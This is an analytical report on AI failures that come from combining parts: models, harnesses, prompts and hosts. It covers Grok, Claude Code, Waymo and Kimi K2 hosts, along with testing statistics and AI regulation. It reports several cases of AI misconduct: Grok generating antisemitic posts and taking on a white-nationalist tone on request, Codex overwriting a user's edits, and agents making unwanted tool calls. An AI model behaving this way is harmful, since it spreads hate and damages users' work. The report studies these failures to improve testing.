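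On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's standing instructions that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in most final answers. The new model, Opus 4.7, tended to write at length, which Anthropic says also makes it better at hard problems. Several weeks of testing had found no decline. After the complaints, engineers removed instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. Both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 3% lower on one evaluation with the new line, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

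That drop could have been due to chance. Anthropic's post does not include a margin of error or the number of evaluations the engineers ran, and the more they ran, the more likely it was that a score would fall by chance. Two months earlier, the company had advised readers to doubt leads of less than three points unless the test setups matched. Here, though, the engineers changed one line at a time, and the result was similar in both models. If the drop was real, the similar results suggest that the instruction was generally harmful rather than unusually bad for one model.

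### Grok's revived instructions, July 2025

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI that replies to posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and repeated antisemitic tropes. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that an update to software that feeds into the bot had accidentally restored some old instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time the night before. The instructions stayed in use for 16 hours, until xAI temporarily disabled the bot.

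Engineers at xAI tested the bot's instructions separately and identified three as responsible. The first was to speak bluntly and not worry about offending people who are "politically correct", the second was to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering, and the third was to reply like a human and be engaging. xAI concluded that these instructions led the bot to reinforce hate speech already in a conversation.

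The failure came from combining an instruction to match the user's tone with hateful posts and a model that would agree with them. The same instruction is harmless in a conversation about gardening, and a chatbot can answer a hateful post without agreeing with it.

xAI described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model that powers @grok", according to NewsNation's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy*. Its head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, gave more detail in an August letter to members of Congress, which Jewish Insider obtained. She wrote that xAI had not changed the model's parameters, training data or fine-tuning, and that the fault was confined to the software connecting Grok to X.

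That may well be true of what changed, but the model could still have played a part. None of the three instructions mentioned Jews or Hitler. The model produced that content from what it had learned in training and what it read on X, and a different model might have refused. In July, lawmakers had asked xAI why people should not conclude that the posts reflected patterns in the model's training data and weights.

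Mediaite's *CNN Correspondent Directs Grok AI to Adopt 'White Nationalist Tone' During Experiment* reports that a CNN correspondent asked Grok, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT whether people should be careful around Jews. All three gave non-hateful answers. She then told each to answer in an edgy, white nationalist tone. Gemini and ChatGPT refused, and Grok complied. The instruction was the same for all three, so the difference came from the models or from other software around them. However, she made only one attempt with each chatbot, and her instruction was much more explicit than the ones xAI had revived.

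The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, also ran a larger test, assessing more than 25,000 chats with six models for *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026). Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk's Grok just ranked worst among AI chatbots* reports that Grok scored 21 out of 100 and Claude, the best, scored 80. The results came out six months after the incident and cover how well models recognise and counter extremist content, so they are only indirect evidence about why Grok followed the July instructions.

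Other evidence supports xAI's emphasis on the instructions. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes a business version of Grok that runs without the public bot's instructions and gave much more neutral answers to a set of political questions. This result is consistent with the CNN experiment, because a model can behave well by default and still be unusually easy to push into behaving badly.

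The best rival explanation is that a different instruction helped cause the failure. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the 4 July weekend xAI had deliberately told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. If that instruction was an important cause, the failure came partly from a decision and not only from an accident. xAI did not include it among the three lines it blamed, and The Decoder reports that on 15 July the company brought back a prompt allowing such answers. Outsiders would need the exact instructions and conversations to check whether the instruction contributed.

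A related fault appeared soon afterwards in Grok 4, a new version of the model. When users asked for its surname, which it did not have, it searched the web and sometimes found the "MechaHitler" meme. The search tool was working normally, but it returned the bot's earlier output to the model as input. When users asked Grok 4 what it thought, it sometimes searched for the views of xAI or its owner, Elon Musk. xAI said it changed the prompts to reduce both problems (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). For the searches for Musk's views, xAI also said that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works" (The Decoder, *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*, 2025), so it accepted that changing the prompts was not enough in that case.

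It is unclear what xAI tested before the July update. Lim said the company runs "extensive evaluations" before any update. In the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), lawmakers asked which tests xAI had run before the updates and whether any had shown warning signs. They also noted that in May, xAI had blamed an earlier antisemitic comment on an unauthorised change and promised to stop anyone from modifying Grok's prompts without review. If xAI tested the model without the revived instructions, the model could have passed every test and still behaved as it did on X.

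### What counts of causes show

Interaction contributed to all four cases, but they are weak evidence of how often it contributes to failures in general. They are famous, well documented and useful for discussing interactions, so they are far from a random sample. People usually don't write postmortems when a model simply gets an answer wrong. Even if the four failures had been drawn at random, the true share involving interaction could plausibly be below half, since a share of 47% would still produce four out of four about one time in 20. The cases also don't show how many similar systems ran without trouble, and three of the four accounts come mainly from the companies responsible.

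*Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,037 bug reports from four open-source projects: the coding assistants Codex and Gemini-CLI, and the agent-building tools LangChain and CrewAI. Of these reports, 255 (8.4%) described bugs that appear only when the model gives a particular kind of response and the harness handles it badly. The share ranged from 7.5% in Gemini-CLI to 11% in CrewAI.

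A bug in Gemini-CLI shows how a failure can start between parts. The model's description of a code change contained backticks. The harness passed the description to the operating system's command line, which treats text between backticks as a command to run, and part of the description disappeared. The description was valid, and the command line worked as designed.

The harness also determined what users saw when a model supplied tool inputs that the harness could not handle. In LangChain, 11 of 12 such bugs caused a crash. In Gemini-CLI, 13 of 29 made the agent retry repeatedly, and in CrewAI, 5 of 7 produced a raw error message. Someone who saw only these symptoms might think they came from different kinds of fault.

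The 8.4% figure could underestimate interaction failures. The most common symptom, in 108 of the 255 bugs, was a wrong result with no warning, and users are less likely to report problems they do not notice. The definition also leaves out interactions that do not depend on a particular model response. Claude Code's caching bug would probably not count, because the harness deleted the reasoning whatever the model wrote. The figure could also be too high, because some of the 255 might be ordinary harness defects, such as failing to check for a missing input. The researchers kept only reports with enough discussion or a proposed fix, and these may not be typical.

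Developers often took no clear position on where to make a repair. They accepted a change to the harness for 62 of the 255 bugs and said that the model needed to improve for 39. They discussed another 116 without settling on either, and did not respond to the remaining 38. Their position depended partly on the type of bug. When the model had supplied unexpected tool inputs, developers changed the harness in 22 cases and blamed the model in 5. When it had ignored instructions, they changed the harness in 11 and blamed the model in 22. In only 19 of all the cases, users asked for a change to the harness and developers blamed the model instead. In one of these, Codex overwrote a user's edits, and the user suggested that the harness check whether a file had changed before altering it. A developer replied that OpenAI had tried this and that the problem needed fixing "at the model level".

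Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, studied serious incidents at Microsoft between 2020 and early 2024. They attributed 27.2% to infrastructure faults such as bad chips, 24.5% to configuration, 21.5% to code bugs, 14.1% to customers using the service incorrectly and 12.7% to mistakes by the staff running it. They had no category for faults in the model itself, though 14.5% of the incidents involved invalid outputs.

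The share of incidents that count as interaction failures can range from one in 16 to one in three, depending on the definition. Bugs that required changes to several services made up 6.3% of incidents. Adding configuration updates that conflicted with other components brings the total to 12.7%, and adding code that let through data the model could not use brings it to 19.4%. If incorrect use by customers also counts, the total is 33.5%.

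Chen, Yan and colleagues also assigned each incident to a single main category, even when several applied. *When Agents Fail* (2026) similarly labels each agent bug with the one component that started it, or marks the component as unknown. Such labels help developers decide which team should look at a bug, but they cannot record that a failure needed both a model's output and a harness's response to it. A low count of interactions may therefore only reflect the labeling method. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) mentions larger studies, of 929 problems in inference software and 1,026 bugs in software for building agents. More bugs would make the percentages more precise, but the categories would still have to allow for more than one cause.

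### Records that would settle the question

To estimate the share of failures that involve interactions between parts to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, researchers would need a random sample of about 385 failures, including minor ones and near misses. Microsoft's database already contains hundreds of thousands of incidents related to generative AI, so there are enough failures to sample. To calculate how often interactions cause harm, researchers would also need to know how many times people had used each system.

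Each record should identify the exact versions of the model, inference software and harness, and include everything that passed between them during the failure. It should also list each part's requirements as they stood before the failure and the tests it had passed. Otherwise investigators can decide afterwards that a part violated a requirement that nobody had set, and misclassify a failure between parts as a fault in one of them. Two reviewers could then classify each failure independently, naming as many causes as the evidence supports.

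The most useful evidence would come from replaying failures with one part changed at a time. For Grok, investigators could run the same conversations on both Grok and another model, with and without the revived instructions. If only Grok with those instructions produced hateful replies, the model and the instructions would both have been necessary. If both models did so with the instructions, the instructions would be the main cause. Each combination would need many runs, since a failure that occurs in 5% of replays needs about 60 runs to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. For a car, the replay would also have to be closed-loop, with other road users who react to what the car does.

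## Can tests of the whole system find what separate tests miss?

A replay can explain a failure only after it has happened. To find failures earlier, developers can run the assembled system on realistic tasks. A small test can reveal a large effect, as one with 50 harmful requests did for GPT-5.2 in the chemistry harness DrugAgent. Failures that are rare or depend on several conditions at once need far more testing.

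### How much a clean record proves

Suppose testers run a coding assistant $n$ times and it never does anything destructive. If the true chance of a destructive action is $p$ in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The testers can rule out any value of $p$ that would have made their clean record very unlikely. At 95% confidence, "very unlikely" means a chance below 5%, so the highest value they cannot rule out satisfies

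$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{or}\qquad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, which gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

300 clean runs show that the failure rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs. At 80 cents each, the price researchers paid for standard programming tasks, those runs would cost $24,000, which many companies could afford.

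One failure raises the limit to about $4.7/n$, so the testers need 47,000 runs to support the same claim. Even an assistant with a true failure rate of 1 in 20,000, half the permitted maximum, has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 runs.

The runs also have to be independent and resemble real use. Thirty thousand runs might be 100 tasks repeated 300 times each. If the assistant deletes the wrong data whenever a project has two databases with similar names, and none of the 100 tasks includes such a project, repeating them more will not reveal the fault. The number of different tasks matters more here than the number of runs. If 100 tasks chosen at random from real work all pass, that rules out only faults that affect more than about 3% of tasks.

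### Six hundred versions of one assistant

A company might offer its assistant with a choice of 4 models, 5 harnesses, 10 sets of tools and 3 standing prompts. That makes 4 × 5 × 10 × 3 = 600 different systems. Testing each one 30,000 times would take 18 million runs and cost $14.4 million.

The company could instead spread 30,000 runs evenly over all 600 systems, with 50 runs each. If no run failed, the average failure rate would be below 1 in 10,000. But the average would still be only 1 in 10,000 if one system failed in 6% of its runs and the other 599 never failed, so a low average doesn't rule out a high failure rate for some customers.

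Software engineers often compromise by using *pairwise testing*, in which they choose a smaller set of systems where every pair of settings appears at least once. Here there are 50 pairs of a tool set and a harness, and each system contains only one of them, so the testers need at least 50 systems. They can cover every pair of settings with exactly 50 by numbering the tool sets $t$ from 0 to 9 and the harnesses $h$ from 0 to 4, then building one system for each pair of $t$ and $h$. They choose the model by the remainder when $t+h$ is divided by 5, and the prompt by the remainder when $t+2h$ is divided by 5. There are more remainders than models or prompts, so the testers assign more than one remainder to some models and prompts.

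At 30,000 runs each, testing the 50 systems takes 1.5 million runs, a twelfth of the full number. Testers who only want to catch faults that appear in at least 5% of runs need only 60 runs per system, or 3,000 in all. This smaller test could be used to look for large effects like DrugAgent's.

Pairwise testing can miss any fault that needs three settings at once. The 50 systems include a quarter of the 200 combinations of tool set, harness and model. For example, pairwise testing can miss the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and outside communication. If testers can switch each of these on or off, one test with everything off and three tests with exactly two abilities on will cover every pair of settings, but no test will have all three on.

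It also misses conditions that nobody listed. The Claude Code bug that passed unit and end-to-end tests appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Testers could have added "idle or not" as a fifth setting without raising the minimum of 50 systems, but only if they had thought of it.

### Hundreds of millions of miles

Testing driverless cars as whole systems can take a very large number of miles. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same formula to deaths on American roads, which occurred at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

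That is the minimum, because it assumes a perfect record. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths. At human drivers' death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much more common, so a few million miles can support a claim about them. Kalra and Paddock point out that safety becomes harder to measure as the cars become safer.

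Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. In its own analysis, Waymo found 82% fewer crashes with injuries than average human drivers would have had in the same areas. It also found 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, about 3 instead of about 58, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not driven enough miles. Even with no deaths, its total would be just short of the 275 million miles needed.

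*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, independently supports the general finding. It examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers. The difference ranged from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

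All such comparisons depend on where and when the cars drive. Another engineer used Kalra and Paddock's graph to work out how far a fleet would have to drive. Martyn Thomas (2016) replied, in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, that the cars must also meet the same range of conditions as human drivers do, and as often as human drivers do.

### A new version of the software

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Fortune that most of Waymo's miles came from software that has since changed (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). Waymo combines all versions of its software in one analysis, partly because dividing them would leave too few miles for each.

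Suppose a new version drives 10 million miles without a serious crash. By the $3/n$ rule, its rate of serious crashes is below 0.3 per million miles. Human drivers in Waymo's comparison have a rate of 0.21, so proving that the new version is at least as safe as they are would take more driving, about 14 million miles without a serious crash. Less serious crashes provide an earlier warning. At Waymo's average rate, a version would have about 7 crashes with injuries in 10 million miles, and one twice as dangerous would have about 13.

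When engineers assess each version, they can count the confidence they had in the design beforehand, as with Bloomfield and Rushby's aircraft. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 message on a mailing list for safety engineers, applies similar reasoning to cars. The writer and colleagues have extended it to changes in the car or its use, though strong claims remain hard to prove. For a new version, engineers would have to argue that the change has not undone whatever made the old one safe.

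### Closed lanes

A crash record is also weak evidence about situations it barely includes. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets, because its cars have driven relatively little on freeways. By June 2026, its cars had entered freeway construction zones at least 13 times, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). Waymo responded by updating its software and pausing freeway service, as Miller reports in *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones* (2026). It began gradually restoring freeway rides in late July.

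The problem returned, and recall documents list eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and the company then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide. Waymo recalled all 4,488 vehicles but had not finished a remedy.

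None of the eleven incidents caused a collision or an injury, so crash statistics don't reflect them. But all eleven involved a hazard, and hazards are more common than injuries, so counting hazards shows sooner whether a fix has worked. Eleven incidents in 40 days is about one every 3.6 days. If the cars returned to the same amount of freeway driving with a new fix, 11 days without an incident would be enough to show that the rate had fallen, and about 109 days without one would show that it had fallen by 90%. Both figures are probably too low, because several cars can enter the same closure, and those incidents are not independent.

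Waymo cannot collect this evidence from driverless cars while they are off the freeways. It is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, who can intervene before a mistake becomes dangerous.

The second November recall followed a rarer combination of events. A car obeyed a police officer directing traffic at an intersection, something briefly blocked the officer from view, and there was a collision, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A test programme could cover both officers directing traffic and obstructed views, yet never block the officer from view while the car is carrying out a manoeuvre the officer directed.

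### A model that worked for longer than its tests

Language-model agents can also go beyond the conditions they were tested in by working on a task for longer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for very long tasks. During limited internal use, staff observed failures that the pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, created new evaluations, added monitoring, and then restored limited access.

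A short test can be misleading about a long task even if the risk at each step is the same. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going badly wrong, a 20-step task has a 0.2% chance and a 2,000-step task has an 18% chance. A model may also behave differently late in a long session, in which case extrapolating from short tasks would give the wrong answer.

OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour. It based its new evaluations on the failures staff had seen. These evaluations should help prevent those failures from recurring, but they are weaker evidence about failures no one has seen yet.

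### Deciding what to test again

Testing everything after every change is rarely practical. In *change-impact analysis*, engineers trace which parts of a system depend on the part they are about to change, and repeat only the tests that involve those parts. At the company with 600 systems, updating one tool set affects 60 systems, updating one harness affects 120, and updating one model affects 150. Even the tool set update would require 1.8 million runs to establish a rate of 1 in 10,000 for each affected system, so the company would probably combine this analysis with pairwise testing.

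The method works best for ordinary code, where a program can list every function that calls the one an engineer has edited. Nobody can make such a list for a retrained model, because training that corrects one behaviour may alter others that seem unrelated. It is safest to assume that any test involving the model is out of date.

Engineers also need to recognise which changes could affect the system. *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Martinez and colleagues, 2023) evaluates a model together with the files and data processing around it. It notes that someone could subvert the system by altering a threshold in a settings file, without any sophisticated attack on the model. An honest mistake in the same file could do similar damage. The National Academies warn that small changes in training data, model parameters, configuration or surroundings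 can have very large effects on a system. In August 2025, a routine rebalancing of Anthropic's servers made a routing error worse, which its engineers could have predicted only if they had known about the error.

Repairing a system also changes it. Some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for a school bus, then passed it while its red lights were still flashing. Waymo said it had updated all the affected cars by November 2025. A year later, the US road-safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents came after it, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Schools recorded 19 violations in Austin and 6 in Atlanta.

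Waymo responds that it has received no school-bus citations since March, as St-Pierre reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026). How reassuring that is depends on how many stopped buses the cars have met. Schools close for much of the summer, so the cars may have met fewer buses than several months without a citation would suggest. A citation also requires someone to notice and report the car.

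### Releasing in stages

In a *staged release*, a company gives a new version to a small group first and expands it if nothing goes wrong. Suppose an assistant has a million sessions a day and a new version has a fault that causes harm in 1 session in 10,000. If everyone gets the new version at once, about 100 sessions will be harmful on the first day. If 1% of sessions use it, the company should expect about three harmful sessions in the first three days and has a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

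Staged release works only if someone notices the harm and the first users resemble the later ones. Anthropic's own staff used the version of Claude Code with the caching bug and did not find the bug. Waymo had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). That kept the closed-lane problem out of the other eight, but road workers in those five were already exposed to it. Staged release is much easier to defend when people can undo the mistakes.

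Companies can also keep testing a product after full release by running a fixed set of tasks on the live service every day. This can reveal unannounced changes, such as a supplier's update to its model, but it is too slow for rare faults. At 1,000 test tasks a day, it would take about a month to have a 95% chance of catching a fault that appears once in 10,000 tasks. By then, users with a million sessions a day would have encountered it about 3,000 times. For rare harms, a company learns much more by checking the outcomes of real sessions, as far as privacy rules permit.

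The National Academies say that learned components need continuous evaluation in use, but they found little guidance on it in research or standards. Such evaluation is even harder for outsiders. In the United States, companies must report crashes of self-driving cars but not how far the cars have driven, so the IIHS researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily. The institute's president said the current system could not support continuous monitoring of a large expansion of self-driving cars.

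### When a test programme is good enough

A developer who wants to show that a test programme is sufficient should first state a claim that the tests could disprove. The claim would name the harm and its highest acceptable rate, as in "fewer than 1 in 10,000 sessions delete live data without consent", along with the versions of each part and the conditions of use.

The developer could then check whether the tests find known faults. One team would plant interaction faults, such as a late message or a summary that omits an instruction, in a copy of the system. Another team would test the copy without knowing what the faults were. A high detection rate would be encouraging, but only about faults similar to the planted ones. When Xiong and colleagues planted small faults in the output-handling code of ten agents, the developers' tests caught only 34% of the faults.

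Two teams working independently can also estimate how many real faults they have both missed. Suppose one finds 40 faults, the other finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The second team found 24 of the first team's 40, or 60%. If it found the same share of all the faults, there are $30/0.6 = 50$ in total. The teams have found 46 between them, so they have missed about four. The true number missed is probably higher, because faults that are easy for one team to find tend to be easy for the other.

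The strongest evidence would be the testing programme's own record. Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether each new version is ready, and treats its crash statistics as a later check on that process. In such a check, each approved version counts as one trial, however many miles it drives. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of approved versions contain a serious fault that testing missed, a company would need about 60 approved versions in a row without such a fault. At one new version a month, that would take five years, and a major change to the company's testing methods would restart the count.

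## Who must test the combination when different companies supply the parts?

Waymo can test each new version as a whole because it controls the driving software, the fleet and the results. For a coding assistant, one company may train the model, a second may run the weights on its servers and sell access, and a third may write the harness and sell the product. The model's developer does not know what the product is for. The product's maker cannot inspect the model's training, and may not know which inference software or numerical precision the host uses. Any of these companies can change its part without testing it with the other parts.

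### The same weights on different servers

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 models, and many companies host copies and sell access to them. After users gave feedback about the accuracy of K2's tool calls, Moonshot built a test to compare these hosts. Moonshot sent each host the same 4,000 requests and compared the responses with those from its own service. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* gives results from 15 November 2025 for two versions, K2-0905 and K2 Thinking.

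One measure is the share of tool calls in the format that the tool requires. A harness usually cannot run a call with a missing or misplaced field. The other is whether the host's copy calls a tool on the same requests as Moonshot's copy. If both copies call a tool on $B$ requests, only the host's on $X$ and only Moonshot's on $Y$, the agreement score is

$$F = \frac{2B}{2B+X+Y}.$$

The model's outputs are partly random, so even repeated runs on Moonshot's own service do not fully match. These runs scored 84% on average for K2-0905 and 76% for K2 Thinking. Moonshot therefore accepts scores above 80% and 73%, respectively. The table covers the eight outside hosts that Moonshot tested with both versions.

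| Host | Valid calls, K2-0905 | Valid calls, K2 Thinking | Agreement with Moonshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 100% | 100% | Acceptable for both |
| Infinigence | 100% | 99.9% | Acceptable for both |
| SiliconFlow | 99.8% | 99.0% | Acceptable for both |
| NovitaAI | 100% | 96.5% | Too low for K2 Thinking |
| DeepInfra | 100% | 86.9% | Acceptable for both |
| Chutes | 96.7% | 83.0% | Too low for K2 Thinking |
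| AtlasCloud | 72.4% | 95.7% | Acceptable for both |
| Together | 72.0% | 84.6% | Acceptable for both |

Each host made more than a thousand tool calls per version, so chance explains only two or three percentage points of these differences. A host's results with one version poorly predicted its results with the other. DeepInfra fell from 100% to 86.9%, while AtlasCloud improved by 23 points. If 87% of calls are valid and errors are independent, only about a quarter of ten-call tasks will have no invalid calls, and the harness determines what happens after an invalid call in the rest.

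Low agreement on when to call a tool may be more dangerous than invalid calls, because an invalid call usually fails visibly, while a valid but unwanted call may run. With K2 Thinking, Chutes's copy called a tool on 3,657 of the 4,000 requests and Moonshot's on 1,958. The agreement score of 68.1% implies that both called a tool on about 1,910 requests, so Chutes's copy called one on about 1,750 requests where Moonshot's did not.

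Moonshot's advice to hosts suggests some causes. K2 relies on the labels on earlier tool calls following a particular pattern, and Moonshot's own service rewrites them to fit before they reach the model. If a host skips this step, the model may write malformed labels. Moonshot also recommends newer inference software and a method that forces tool calls into the right format. So some of the reliability of Moonshot's own service came from software outside the weights. In contract terms, the model's guarantee depended on an assumption that some hosts did not know about. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports that an engineer got what they called a "broken" result when they first tried to match Moonshot's results using the published weights and vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models.

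Moonshot competes with these hosts. It also uses its own service as the standard, and a host can differ from that standard without being worse. It tested many of the hosts through OpenRouter, an intermediary that could have introduced errors. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) cites a test by Andon Labs that also found better tool calls on Moonshot's own service. Moonshot published its own test program and half of the requests, so others can run their own checks. But a host could pass Moonshot's test and still be unsafe in a particular product, because the test doesn't include the product's harness or the effects of its actions.

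### What a model's developer must pass on in the EU

The European Union's AI Act treats models and systems separately. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a *general-purpose AI model* as one that can perform a wide range of tasks and go into many different systems. It defines an *AI system* as one that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual surroundings. According to the European Commission, an AI agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as a system because it usually has an interface. The *provider* of a model or system is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A coding assistant can have one provider for its model and another for the system.

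The European Commission's *Article 53* requires the model's provider to give companies that build on the model documents that convey "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and help them meet their own duties under the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex XII* reproduces the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, its input formats, how it interacts with outside hardware and software, and the relevant software versions. A full account of K2's expected labels would fit well under those headings. The list does not mention test results, which go into separate documentation that the provider must give to regulators on request.

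According to the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, developers that sign a voluntary code of practice agree to answer a product maker's request for further necessary information within 14 days, unless circumstances are exceptional. They also keep old versions of the documentation for ten years, which would help someone investigating a failure in an older product.

These duties already apply, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026) confirms that the July 2026 amendments did not postpone them. But Article 53 exempts providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and instructions for use, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. Third parties often host such models.

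The host's position is less clear. CERRE (2025), a Brussels research centre, calls platforms that host many models influential intermediaries that the Act "barely contemplates". A company that modifies a model can become its provider, but not automatically, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) describes one threshold, which is a modification that uses a third as much computing power as the original training. Running the weights at lower precision, or with a different version of the inference software, uses almost no training computation, so a host could change a model's behaviour considerably without coming near that threshold.

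### When the product's maker takes over

The strictest rules apply to *high-risk* systems, which include those used in hiring, education and critical infrastructure, and certain safety components of regulated products. The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, show that the system is accurate and robust enough, and keep logs. These duties concern the system in its intended use, so they come closest to requiring a test of the combination.

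A company that builds such a system and sells it under its own name is its provider from the start. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, another company becomes a provider and takes on the duties if it puts its name on an existing high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The manufacturer of certain regulated products, such as lifts and toys, also counts as the provider of a high-risk safety component sold with the product under its name. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives the example of a company that becomes a high-risk provider by using a general-purpose chat system to rank job applicants. The change of purpose is enough, even if the company alters nothing in the chat system. He finds it less clear what happens when staff rank applicants themselves but use a general assistant to summarise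 the CVs.

In cases like these, the original provider must help the new one. The July 2026 amendments spelled out that this help includes, where relevant, technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But the original provider owes none of it if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. It has another reason to exclude high-risk uses. Draft guidance would put a multi-purpose system under the high-risk rules unless its documents, marketing and contracts consistently exclude such uses, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. A recruiter who ignores the exclusion becomes the provider and has no right to the original provider's help.

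Article 25 also requires a written agreement between a high-risk system's provider and its suppliers, covering the information, technical access and other help the provider needs. The amended text names AI models explicitly. This requirement has no equivalent exclusion, and Schnurr says it is unclear whether a supplier that forbids high-risk uses can still have duties under it.

None of these high-risk duties apply yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) for systems with listed purposes such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) for systems embedded in regulated products. If a type of system is already on the market by its new date, systems of that type are exempt from the duties until their design changes significantly.

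Even when the duties apply, they may not cover every combination. Schnurr imagines a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors, each of which has passed its own assessment. One estimates a patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward afterwards. The first vendor recalibrates its system on newer patients, making it more accurate for elderly people. The unchanged alarm system may then perform worse, because the scores it receives no longer mean what they did when its vendor tested it. The update was part of the first vendor's approved plan, so it probably does not count as a substantial modification or require a new assessment. Schnurr leaves open who would be responsible for the change in the combined risk.

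### American laws concentrate on developers

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), regulates companies that train *frontier models*, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. A developer must publish a model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use by the time it releases the model. If the developer and its affiliates together have annual revenue above $500 million, it must also publish its framework for managing catastrophic risks and summaries of its risk assessments. These duties do not apply to a company that only writes a harness.

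The law's definition of deployment includes supplying a model for "combination with other software", so its drafters expected combinations. But the law counts a risk as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. An assistant that wipes one company's database would almost never qualify. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute" to the harm. After a larger disaster, investigators might have to settle how much the model contributed, as with Grok.

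New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, adds annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

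The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would go further by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Transformer's December 2026 article *The strongest AI bills yet* says most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start.

| Rule | Who has the duty | What it concerns | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 53 | Model's provider | The model | Now |
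| EU, high-risk requirements | System's provider, often the product maker | The system in its intended use | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU, Article 25 | Original provider and suppliers | Help for the high-risk provider | Same dates |
| California SB 53 | Developer | Catastrophic risk from frontier models | Since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developer | Safety frameworks and incidents | 1 January 2027 |
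| Illinois SB 315 | Large developer | Independent audits, among other duties | Start of 2027, audits from 2028 |
| Draft SAFE AI Act | Developer | Models' unintended actions against third parties | Not law |

Until December 2027, nothing in the table requires anyone to test a product assembled from several companies' parts. Other laws, such as those on medical devices or cars, may require it.

### Developer or product maker?

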